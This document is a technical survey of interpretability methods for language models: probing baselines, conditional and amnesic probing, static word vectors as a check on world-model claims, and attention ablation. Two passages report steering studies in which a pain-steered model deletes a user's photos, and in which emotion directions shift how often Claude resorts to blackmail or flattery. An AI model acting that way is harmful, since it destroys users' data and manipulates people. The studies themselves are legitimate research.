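The clearest case is token identity, which layer 0 holds in full. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to map each layer's vectors back to the embedding table and pick the closest token. At layer 0 the probe could succeed by leaving the vector unchanged. In versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and in two text-embedding models, accuracy was high in the early layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered before falling again near the output. This affects any probe whose label depends on particular words. A part-of-speech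 curve could dip in the middle of the model and recover later only because the word became harder and then easier to identify from the vector.

A steep rise may also come from a faulty baseline. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) collected 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four sentence patterns, such as those of "He fought his way to the top" and "She gave him a book". They used linear probes on single words to identify the pattern. All the probes scored near the chance level of 25% at layer 1, and they exceeded 90% from layer 2 on. Clustering by pattern, measured separately, peaked at layer 4.

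The score at layer 1 is suspiciously low. The object in every sentence of the "way" pattern is the word "way", so a probe given only the object's embedding should identify those 200 sentences and get 50% right overall, even if it guesses among the other three patterns. A chance score is expected only for the marker that opens every sentence, and only at layer 0, where its vector is always the same. If layer 1 is the output of the first block, as the numbering of the cluster measure suggests, a chance score on the object is even harder to explain. Liu and Wu report no random-label control to show whether the probes could fit a simple rule there. The jump at layer 2 is therefore weak evidence that BERT builds these patterns from context.

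### Subtracting the baseline or conditioning on it

Researchers often summarise a curve by each layer's gain over the embeddings. Hewitt and colleagues call this baselined probing, and their 2021 paper proposes conditional probing as an alternative. With Perf for a probe's performance on held-out data:

    baselined:     Perf(layer)  −  Perf(embedding)
    conditional:   Perf([embedding; layer])  −  Perf([embedding; 0])

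The square brackets mean that the probe receives two vectors joined end to end. In the last term, zeros replace the layer's vector to keep the two probes the same size. Baselined probing penalises a layer for any information lost since the embedding. Conditional probing includes the embedding in the probe's input, so the layer only needs to supply what the embedding lacks.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that 40% of the words in a text are "river", always a noun, 40% are "listen", always a verb, and 20% are "run", a noun half the time. The embedding identifies the word. The layer holds a single number, which is 1 for "run" as a noun, −1 for "run" as a verb and 0 for the other two words. The layer therefore holds only the part-of-speech information that the word's identity doesn't provide.

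| Input to a linear probe | Accuracy | Uncertainty left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 1 bit |
| Embedding | 90% | 0.2 bits |
| Layer | 60% | 0.8 bits |
| Embedding and layer | 100% | 0 bits |

A probe on the layer alone gets every "run" right but has to guess on the other 80% of words, so its accuracy is 60%. Baselined probing subtracts the embedding probe's 90% and gives −30 points, as if the layer had only removed information. Conditional probing gives the probe both the embedding and the layer, which raises accuracy from 90% to 100%. The 10-point gain comes entirely from the ambiguous word.

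The last column of the table uses V-information, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced and Hewitt and colleagues extended to several inputs. In plain words, it is the amount by which a vector reduces uncertainty about a label for someone who may only use a certain kind of probe. Let V be that family of probes, for instance all linear classifiers, and let f[R](Y) be the probability that probe f gives to the correct label Y after seeing the vector R. Then

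    H_V(Y | R)   =  lowest average of −log₂ f[R](Y) that probes f in V can approach
    I_V(R → Y)   =  H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

V-information is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), where H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that probes in the family V can reach when predicting the label Y from the representation X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without seeing X. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, which no later layer can increase. With a restricted family, a later layer can increase V-information because it may put the label into a form that these probes can read. A probe curve that rises across layers measures this gain.

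Conditional probing estimates the V-information that the layer adds to the embedding:

    I_V(layer → Y | embedding)  =  H_V(Y | embedding) − H_V(Y | embedding, layer)

In the example, the conditional score is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 bits and the baselined score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits. Subtracting the baselined score from the conditional score gives H_V(Y | layer) − H_V(Y | embedding, layer), here 0.8 bits, which is the usable information the embedding has and the layer lacks. Reporting both scores therefore shows how much usable information the layer gained and how much it lost.

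Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo, using linear probes and ELMo's own word embeddings as the baseline. For coarse part of speech, the baselined scores were 0.20 bits at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2, while the conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20. Layer 1 still adds more to the embedding than layer 2 does, but its lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02. The rest of the apparent decline came from losing information the embedding already held. This largely supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that easier access to word identity had made layer 1 look better. The differences are small, though. For sentiment at layer 1, the conditional score was 0.17, below the baselined score of 0.18. In theory that can't happen, since a probe can always ignore the embedding, so errors of about 0.01 bits are to be expected.

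The pattern was similar in RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 blocks. Baselined probing made part-of-speech information appear to decay in the later layers. With conditional probing, the part-of-speech information not available from the embeddings lasted much deeper into the model, and only the information already in the embeddings decayed. Conditioning did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

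A feed-forward layer can raise the conditional score by making something about the word itself easier to read, so a positive score doesn't prove that the layer used context. For labels on single words, a simple additional baseline is a table of how often each word takes each label in the training data. Given enough data, no function of the word alone can predict better than this table, so a probe that beats it has used position or context.

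A linear conditional probe can also miss information that a layer adds. Suppose a layer only marks words that aren't being used as their usual part of speech. The mark and the embedding together determine the label. But the mark is evidence for "verb" when the word is usually a noun and for "noun" when the word is usually a verb, and a linear probe has to give it the same weight in both cases.

### Decodable information that the model does not use

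Even a carefully built curve shows only what a probe can read, not what the model relies on. The standard demonstration is amnesic probing. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final vectors and projected out the directions it used, repeating this until no new linear classifier could beat guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned vectors to BERT's output head and measured how well it still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

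| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

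Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify phrase boundaries with good accuracy, yet removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, though six is a small number for such a test.

In this experiment BERT could see the words it had to predict, and the removal took place just before the output head, so BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the experimenters hid the words, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Removing them from a single layer lowered accuracy most in the middle layers. Removing part of speech, also with the words hidden, lowered accuracy most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read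 part of speech accurately only towards the end of the model. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore a poor guide to where the model depends on a property.

Amnesic probing removes only the information about a property that linear classifiers can find, and later layers can sometimes recover the property. It may also remove too much. For grammatical dependency labels, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random alone reduced word prediction accuracy to 12.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two other removal methods, which should target the property more precisely.

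*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found the same split in small transformers that match opening and closing brackets, a task simple enough for researchers to work out the correct mechanism. Probes could decode which open bracket must close next, the nesting depth, and a distance within the bracket structure. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching open bracket made performance collapse.

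## Static word vectors as a check on claims about what language models represent

Some researchers draw conclusions from probes that go well beyond whether a layer holds a word's part of speech. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ask whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something that reflects the real world. They take their probes as evidence that models have the basic ingredients of a world model. Static word vectors are a check on such claims because they record little more than which words tend to occur together. If a probe on static vectors recovers the same property, high accuracy on the model's activations alone can't show that the model has learned more than those statistics.

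Gurnee and Tegmark gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of places, people and events, one at a time. At each layer they took the vector of the name's last token and fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. The regressions predicted latitude and longitude for 39,585 places around the world, and year of death for 37,539 historical figures. In the largest model, R² on held-out names was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, reached 0.88 and 0.79. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The curves start at layer 1, so they don't show how much a probe could have read from the token embeddings.

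Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that the model uses this information. When they set one neuron in Llama-2 7B to different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. Setting another neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" in sentences such as one about the continent's tallest active volcanoes. Static vectors can test only the probing results, not findings like these.

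### How to rerun a published probe

1. Take the published items, labels and split into training and test data.
2. Look up the words of each item in a table of static vectors and average them. Drop any item with no word in the table, and score the language model again on the items that remain.
3. Fit the same kind of probe, choosing its penalty on the training items only.
4. Score it with the original metric. A Llama-2 7B vector has 4,096 numbers and a typical static vector 300, so it is worth repeating the model's probe on its 300 largest principal components.

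In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Elan Barenholtz used static word vectors to check published claims about how language models represent place, time, pain and emotion. He used three public sets of vectors: GloVe (trained on 6 billion tokens), Word2Vec (about 100 billion) and fastText.

The probe's score on static vectors is a lower bound on what word associations can support, because static vectors record those associations crudely. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit", and averaging the vectors discards word order. The vectors also come from far less text than the 2 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama-2. A high score shows that a simple record of associations is enough for the probe to succeed. The language model may still represent only associations when the static score is low, since a better record of them might have scored higher.

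Probing the model's own layer 0 is a different test, because the embedding table is part of the model and training shapes it to suit the layers above. In principle, the table could hold an arbitrary code for each token, with the feed-forward layers supplying everything else about it. A probe at layer 0 would then fail on new names even if simple word counts were enough to predict their locations. So layer 0 is the right baseline for measuring what the model's later layers contribute, while static vectors are the right one for measuring what a probe could get from word associations without the model.

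Real embedding tables contain some information about meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted RoBERTa's 50,265 token embeddings into 200 clusters and inspected them by hand. They call these "static embeddings", though the embeddings are part of the model itself. They found clusters of countries, cities, years, and words for feelings such as "sadness" and "anxiety". But 59 clusters held only special symbols and pieces of words, which a table of whole words would not include.

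Researchers knew well before Llama-2 that word statistics contain geographic information. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) recovered the relative positions of cities from the words that occur with their names in text, and Gupta and colleagues (2015) predicted coordinates, population and GDP from Word2Vec. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) found BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 no better than Word2Vec at predicting the coordinates of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark discuss this work but object that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, and that the largest model tested had 345 million parameters. They did not test static vectors on their own dataset, which is much larger.

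### Places and years of death

Barenholtz used Gurnee and Tegmark's names and split, and extracted new activations from Llama-2 7B and Pythia 2.8B. The table shows results for held-out names that GloVe covers. Cells with two numbers give latitude first, then longitude. The r columns show how well a probe orders places within a country or people within a century.

| Vectors | Places, R² | Within country, r | Year of death, R² | Within century, r |
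| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2, layer 0, last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2, layer 0, mean of tokens | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Pythia, best layer | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2, best layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

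Barenholtz chose the best layer on validation data. When each set of vectors was scored on all the names it covers, averaged word vectors explained roughly half the variance, with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. These scores were well short of Llama-2's. Cutting Llama-2's vectors to 300 components lowered its scores by no more than 0.02, so the larger size of its vectors doesn't explain its lead.

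In the two layer 0 rows, averaging over all of a name's tokens raised R² for year of death from 0.31 to 0.52 without any attention, which shows how much the result depends on names that span several tokens.

That still left the model's embeddings only about level with the static vectors. Barenholtz concludes that assembling names from their tokens doesn't explain the rest of the gap. That seems too strong, because averaging the token vectors is a poor substitute for assembling the name. For example, the average for "Iowa's Dallas County", a name in the dataset, includes the vector for Dallas, the city in Texas. Attention could combine the tokens into a representation of the Iowa county.

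Another of Barenholtz's comparisons suggests that recognising the entity does matter a great deal. Wikipedia2Vec has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, trained to predict which other articles share a link with it and which words surround the links to it. The vectors are static, but each is specific to one place or person. They exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the people, and the next table covers only those.

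| Vectors | Places, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia2Vec, mean of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, best layer | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, best layer | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors have about the same R² as Pythia on coordinates and as Llama-2 on year of death, where the 95% interval for Llama-2's lead in R² is −0.04 to 0.05. But Pythia's median error on coordinates is 1,192 km, half that of the entity vectors. R² weights large errors heavily, so Pythia probably places most names fairly well and some very badly.

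The entity vectors also have two advantages over the language models. Each vector is already tied to a specific entity, whereas a model has to work out the entity from its name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore treats them as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to produce most of the probe's accuracy once the right entity is identified.

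Some of these associations are easy to interpret. Names of places further east have GloVe vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue". Similarity to a single word like these correlates with coordinates at up to 0.45, though none of these words is a place name.

### A map or a list of countries

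Gurnee and Tegmark point out that their probe could succeed even if the model represented only which country each place is in. Suppose the model has one feature for "is in France", another for "is in Japan", and so on. The probe could learn where each country lies from its training labels, rather than from the model, and then put every French town in the middle of France.

Barenholtz calculated that predicting the mean coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A probe could therefore reach an R² of 0.9 without any geographic information finer than the country. For year of death, predicting the mean of the right century gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

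To test for geographic detail within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's mean from both the predicted and the true coordinates and correlated what was left. A probe that puts every town at the centre of its country gets zero. Llama-2 got 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, which is clearly better than GloVe but still poor. Replacing each of its predictions with the average prediction for the town's country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the local detail in the predictions was mostly noise.

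These correlations understate what the activations contain, though. Nearly all the variance in coordinates lies between countries, so a probe fitted to predict coordinates gains little from placing locations correctly within a country. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that was linearly predictable from the country and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. He then also removed whatever the static vectors could linearly predict beyond country membership, and the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Much of Llama-2's information about location within a country is therefore absent from the averaged word vectors, at least in linear form. Within centuries, the correlation was only 0.13, and it fell to 0.03.

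Leaving whole regions out of the probe's training data also helps test whether a model represents a map or only a list of places. Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time. For each target place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. In Llama-2 7B, leaving a country out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.170. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence for learned spatial features, and add that a hierarchy of membership features could produce the same result.

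When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every probe had a negative R², meaning that always predicting the average of the true coordinates would have done better. R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude with Llama-2, −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the entity vectors.

Failing this test is not strong evidence against a map. With the Americas left out, the probe has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training range. Longitude is also an angle, so a model could store places accurately as points on a globe without longitude being a linear function of their coordinates.

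The language models had a clearer advantage on dates. Barenholtz divided the years of death into five periods and left out each in turn. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors. Even Llama-2's score is too low to date deaths reliably. The entity vectors had matched Llama-2 on an ordinary split, so two models can score equally on such a split and still differ in how well they generalise.

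### Pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short descriptions of situations, each ending in "I feel:". Half described pain, including grief and humiliation, and the other half were controls that described things such as fear, anger and neutral events. The pain direction is the average vector of the pain sentences minus that of the controls, with the main directions of variation among the controls removed. A sentence's score is its projection onto this direction.

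The measure of separation was AUC, the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control. On held-out sentences, it ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across models. Barenholtz applied the same method to averaged word vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. A keyword-only baseline had reached 0.73.

The pain direction was built by subtracting controls that included fear sentences, which pushes it away from the fear direction by construction. The cosine between the two was 0.12 in the models, and this low similarity had first suggested that the direction was specific to pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions against neutral sentences, the cosine rose to 0.58 in the models and to between 0.54 and 0.61 with static vectors. The static direction was less specific in that it separated pain only weakly from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas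 the models separated the two in every case.

In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran the static baseline themselves and found a similar AUC. They then applied the static directions to a more demanding test of 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults or threatens the model, and in others the user is suffering. In the language models, harm to the model scored 1.03 standard deviations above the user's suffering. With four sets of static vectors, the difference was between −0.44 and 0.30.

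An average of word vectors would barely distinguish "You're an idiot" from "I'm an idiot", because they differ only by a pronoun. But when Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, scores on the pain axis fell in at least 22 of the 25 models, so the direction depends on more than vocabulary. It is less clear whose pain the direction represents. The researchers read the activations just before the model's reply, and they acknowledge that the direction may track whoever speaks next.

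The behavioural evidence is separate from this. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the residual stream, all 25 models responded to neutral prompts with expressions of worthlessness and failure. They also gave a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B a choice of two buttons, one that deleted the user's photos and one that did nothing. The model chose deletion in 75% of trials with the pain direction, 13% with random directions of the same size and 0% with no steering. This doesn't show that the steered model preferred harm, because across four such pairs of buttons it named the harmful one as both the better and the worse choice on 52% of prompts.

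Static vectors produce no text and make no choices, so the baseline can't reproduce or undermine these results. But adding a direction shows its effect at that strength, and the model may not ordinarily use it that way. Removing the pain directions had no visible effect on the replies of 24 of the 25 models, though Tagliabue and colleagues caution that those models showed no distress beforehand that removal could have reduced. In 560 first choices after conversations that activated the direction naturally, the model never pressed the photo button.

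### Emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) made a similar claim about emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Barenholtz describes their method, the model wrote short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, and was told never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Each emotion's direction was the average activation over its stories minus the average over the others. The ban was meant to ensure that the directions captured concepts rather than words.

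The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used stories that an independent researcher had generated with the same prompt but a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These stories cover only 12 emotions. Averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the others with a mean AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Classifying stories with these vectors gave the right emotion for 41% to 51% of them, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion.

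The ban therefore doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary, because a story about grief can avoid "grief" and still be full of words that usually appear near it. Even a direction made only from the static vectors of the emotion names, with no stories, reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. However, the comparison can't show how far Claude is ahead, because Barenholtz reports no language model's score on these stories.

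Barenholtz reports that Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the emotion directions influence how often Claude resorts to blackmail or flattery. They used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Averaged word vectors are nearly identical across such changes, so success on these scenarios is better evidence about the model than success on the stories.

### Two readings of the remaining gap

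The language models did better than averaged word vectors on places, dates and pain, although the entity vectors beat Pythia on year of death. The models may simply have richer associations, learned from more text and attached to whole names and phrases. Or their layers may compute something that associations don't provide, such as a position on a map. The two explanations predict different results:

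| Test | Richer associations | Something new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve the static vectors | The gap keeps shrinking | Part of the gap remains |
| Order items within a country or century | Weak, as neighbours share most of their vocabulary | Clearly better than static vectors |
| Leave out a whole group | The probe fails | The probe still orders the group |
| Contradict the usual associations in the prompt | The vector stays near its usual position | The vector moves to the position described |

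The entity vectors are the best evidence for richer associations, since they closed most of the gap on an ordinary split. The results on unseen periods and the order within countries that remained after removing static information fit the other explanation better. Neither body of evidence is decisive, because better entity vectors might contain the same local order, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of processing context from the effect of more training text.

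The last test in the table is the most promising, and Barenholtz recommends tests of this kind. For example, a prompt might state that in a certain novel Paris is on the coast of Chile, although the word's usual associations would still be with France.

Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, come closer to this by describing small scenes in the prompt, such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes on a Llama 3.2 model recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly. But the word "above" is in the prompt, so an average of static word vectors might do as well. A better test would include "The table is above the cup" and probe for which object is on top. The average couldn't distinguish the two sentences because they contain the same words.

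There is also evidence that context shifts different words in different ways. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared the vectors of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts that drew attention to properties such as sensory ones. The single direction that explained the most variation in how the words moved accounted for at most 15% of it. The pattern of movement was similar across models, and Hu and colleagues argue that co-occurrence statistics can't account for the similarity in how models represent concepts. These results make a purely fixed set of associations less plausible, but they are not evidence of a map.

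How much these tests can settle depends on what counts as an association. If associations can vary with everything earlier in the text, they can account for almost anything a language model does, and the association explanation no longer rules out the alternative. The association explanation is testable only in a limited form, such as the claim that one fixed vector per entity is enough.

Interventions need similar care. If intervening on a neuron changes the decade a model predicts for a song, the neuron could be part of a timeline, or it could make words associated with an era more likely. Evidence that a model has an internal map would be stronger if moving a city's vector along the longitude direction also changed the model's answers about the city's time zone, neighbours and distance from other cities to match its new position.

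## Switching attention off in a trained model

Ablation, or switching attention off in a trained model, tests whether the model relies on attention, which probing can't show. The drop in performance is hard to interpret because it depends on what replaces attention's output, which other layers are still running, and how the change affects later layers.

### The conditions to run

The basic comparison has three conditions, and each adds something to the one before:

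1. The embeddings go straight to the output head.
2. The feed-forward layers run as well, but attention stays off.
3. The full model runs.

The gain from the first condition to the second measures what the trained feed-forward layers can do with single tokens. The gain from the second to the third measures the full effect of restoring attention, which includes attention's own output and whatever the feed-forward layers can do only when they receive that output. Separating these two effects requires a fourth condition, in which attention runs and the feed-forward layers don't.

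Sometimes the result of switching attention off is certain in advance. Indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test for GPT-2 small, gives the model an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The right completion is "John". Without attention, the prediction depends only on the final "to" and its position, not on the names, so accuracy must fall to chance. Comparing the model with and without attention is more informative for a classifier that averages over tokens, or for ordinary text, where the current token already narrows down the next one.

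On ordinary text, the loss with attention off can also be compared with a known limit, such as the 2.04 bits per byte that Belrose and colleagues found for prediction from a single token on the Pile. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 bits per byte with attention on and 3.0 with it off. Missing context can explain only 1.04 bits of the 2.0-bit increase, because a good lookup table would reach 2.04. The other 0.96 bits arise because the remaining layers make poor use of the current token.

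*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes two practical mistakes. The first is trying to remove a single head by setting part of the attention layer's output to zero. The layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them, so this removes a little of every head instead of all of one. The mixing doesn't matter when the whole layer is switched off. The second mistake is measuring only accuracy, which hides changes near chance and near 100%. An ablation can make the right answer much less probable without changing which answer is most probable, so the log probability of the right answer is a better measure.

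### What to put in attention's place

Switching attention off always means replacing its output, because the later layers still need some input in its place. According to Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, the replacement deletes information that the later layers needed and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing.

For example, a classifier might rely on a single component to tell apart its two equally common inputs. Without that component's information, it can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%. Its loss is then 1 bit, which measures how much it needs the component. If the component instead takes the value it has for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, so its loss is infinite and no longer measures how much it needs the component.

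Li and Janson compared replacements on IOI by separately ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers. Their loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's.

| Replacement for the output | What it removes | What it leaves in | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Everything the component adds | Nothing | 0.0584 |
| Its mean over the dataset | Differences between prompts | Whatever the prompts have in common | 0.0405 |
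| Its value on another random prompt | Its connection with this prompt | Information about the wrong prompt | 0.0559 |
| Its value on a matched prompt | The details that differ | Whatever the two prompts share | 0.0296 |
| A constant optimised to hurt least | Differences between prompts | A value that suits the later layers | 0.0035 |

**Zero ablation** replaces an attention output with zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes is an arbitrary value for the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If an attention layer adds nearly the same vector for every text, later layers may depend on that vector as a fixed offset. Setting it to zero then causes harm unrelated to context.

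The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated small sets of units that respond to grammar. The drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models, whose average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar damage from both methods in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads most important for school maths problems lowered performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means.

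When attention's output is replaced with its mean over a dataset, the choice of dataset affects what information remains. Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so the mean over IOI prompts may be enough to make the model predict some name, though not the right one. A mean over general text would not have this effect. Taking a separate mean for each position also gives a rotary model positional information that it otherwise gets only through attention. It can even reveal the prompt, because if one prompt is longer than all the others, the "mean" at its last position is that prompt's own value. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the later positions.

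Researchers can also replace an attention layer's output with its output on another prompt. This value is realistic but contains information about the wrong text. It also typically changes the vector about √2 times as much as substituting the mean does, because the average squared distance between two independent draws is twice the average squared distance from one draw to the mean. Results vary with the prompt that supplies the value, so researchers average over several.

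A matched prompt, which for IOI has the same wording with different names, disrupts the model less. Everything else that attention contributed remains, so this method tests whether the model needs one detail and can't serve as an embedding-only baseline. The two prompts also have to line up token by token. "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" don't line up, because "not" moves every later word by one place. The negation task avoids this problem if the plain sentences use "very" in place of "not".

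**An optimised constant.** Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the original ones. In symbols, with M(x, a) for the model's prediction on input x when the component's output is a:

    a*  =  the constant a that minimises the average loss between M(x, a) and M(x)

No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower loss than the best constant. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might draw, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. For the median component, the loss with the optimised constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 33.0% of the loss with the mean and 17.7% of the loss with a random prompt. The mean would be the best constant if the loss were a squared error and everything downstream were linear.

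The constant is fitted to the task, but it is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about which names occurred. Li and Janson checked whether constants could make unrelated parts of the model do the task. On IOI, a selected set of a few hundred connections between components had a loss of 0.176, while random sets of similar size had an average loss of 2.723. They concede that a constant might still activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

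Another intervention changes the attention weights but keeps attention running. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes a head attend equally to the current position and all earlier ones. The head still mixes information across tokens, so this isn't an embedding-only condition, but it no longer selects among them. Comparing this condition with the full model measures the value of choosing where to attend.

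### How normalisation layers react

Most current models rescale the residual stream before each layer and again before the output head. Setting attention's output to zero usually makes the stream vector shorter, and normalisation then scales it back up to its standard length. The feed-forward layer therefore receives a vector of normal size in which the embedding and all other remaining contributions are larger than usual.

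Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out how this affects the output when nothing but the final normalisation comes after the ablated head. Let S be the number by which normalisation divides the stream in the intact model, and S′ the same number after ablation. The head's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the correct token without going through any other layer. Then

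    change in logit  =  (S/S′ − 1) · original logit  +  (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the right answer's logit is originally 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the normalisation scale stays the same (S/S′ = 1), removing the head lowers the logit by 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. If S/S′ is 1.06, the change is 0.60 − 0.53 = +0.07, so removing the head raises the logit even though the head contributed positively to it.

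Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia 160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 100% of those tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with a value from another text. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or freezing the scale at its value in the intact model. The drawback of freezing for an embedding-only baseline is that the scale comes from a run with attention, so it gives each layer one number per position that may depend on the context.

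### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

During training, every layer after the first attention layer received inputs that included attention's output. With attention off, these layers receive inputs unlike any they trained on, and their outputs may make no sense. The drop in performance then comes from both the loss of context and the disruption of layers that could otherwise have kept working.

Li and Janson's results suggest that most of the loss from zeroing a component can come from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs, rather than from missing information. An optimised constant holds no more information about the prompt than zero does, so missing information can't explain the roughly 89% of the loss that the constant avoids for the median component. However, they tested only single components on one narrow task. Replacing every attention layer at once changes the inputs to later layers much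 more, and there may be no set of constants that keeps them similar to the inputs those layers received in training.

Checking whether the activations look unusual doesn't show whether they will mislead the later layers. Li and Janson point out that almost any change produces a combination of activations that the model would never produce on its own, because the values of the other neurons nearly determine the value of any one neuron. Many such combinations are harmless, while an ordinary activation can mislead the later layers if it belongs to another prompt.

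A better control compares the ablation with a random disturbance of the same size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for an image model that uses attention in only some of its blocks. If a random vector of the same length at the same position reduces performance as much, the drop reflects the size of the change rather than the loss of what the block had computed. For single heads, the audit of GPT-2 small used 1,000 random sets of heads as a control. The five heads that looked most important on one set of prompts had a clearly larger effect on new prompts than the random sets did.

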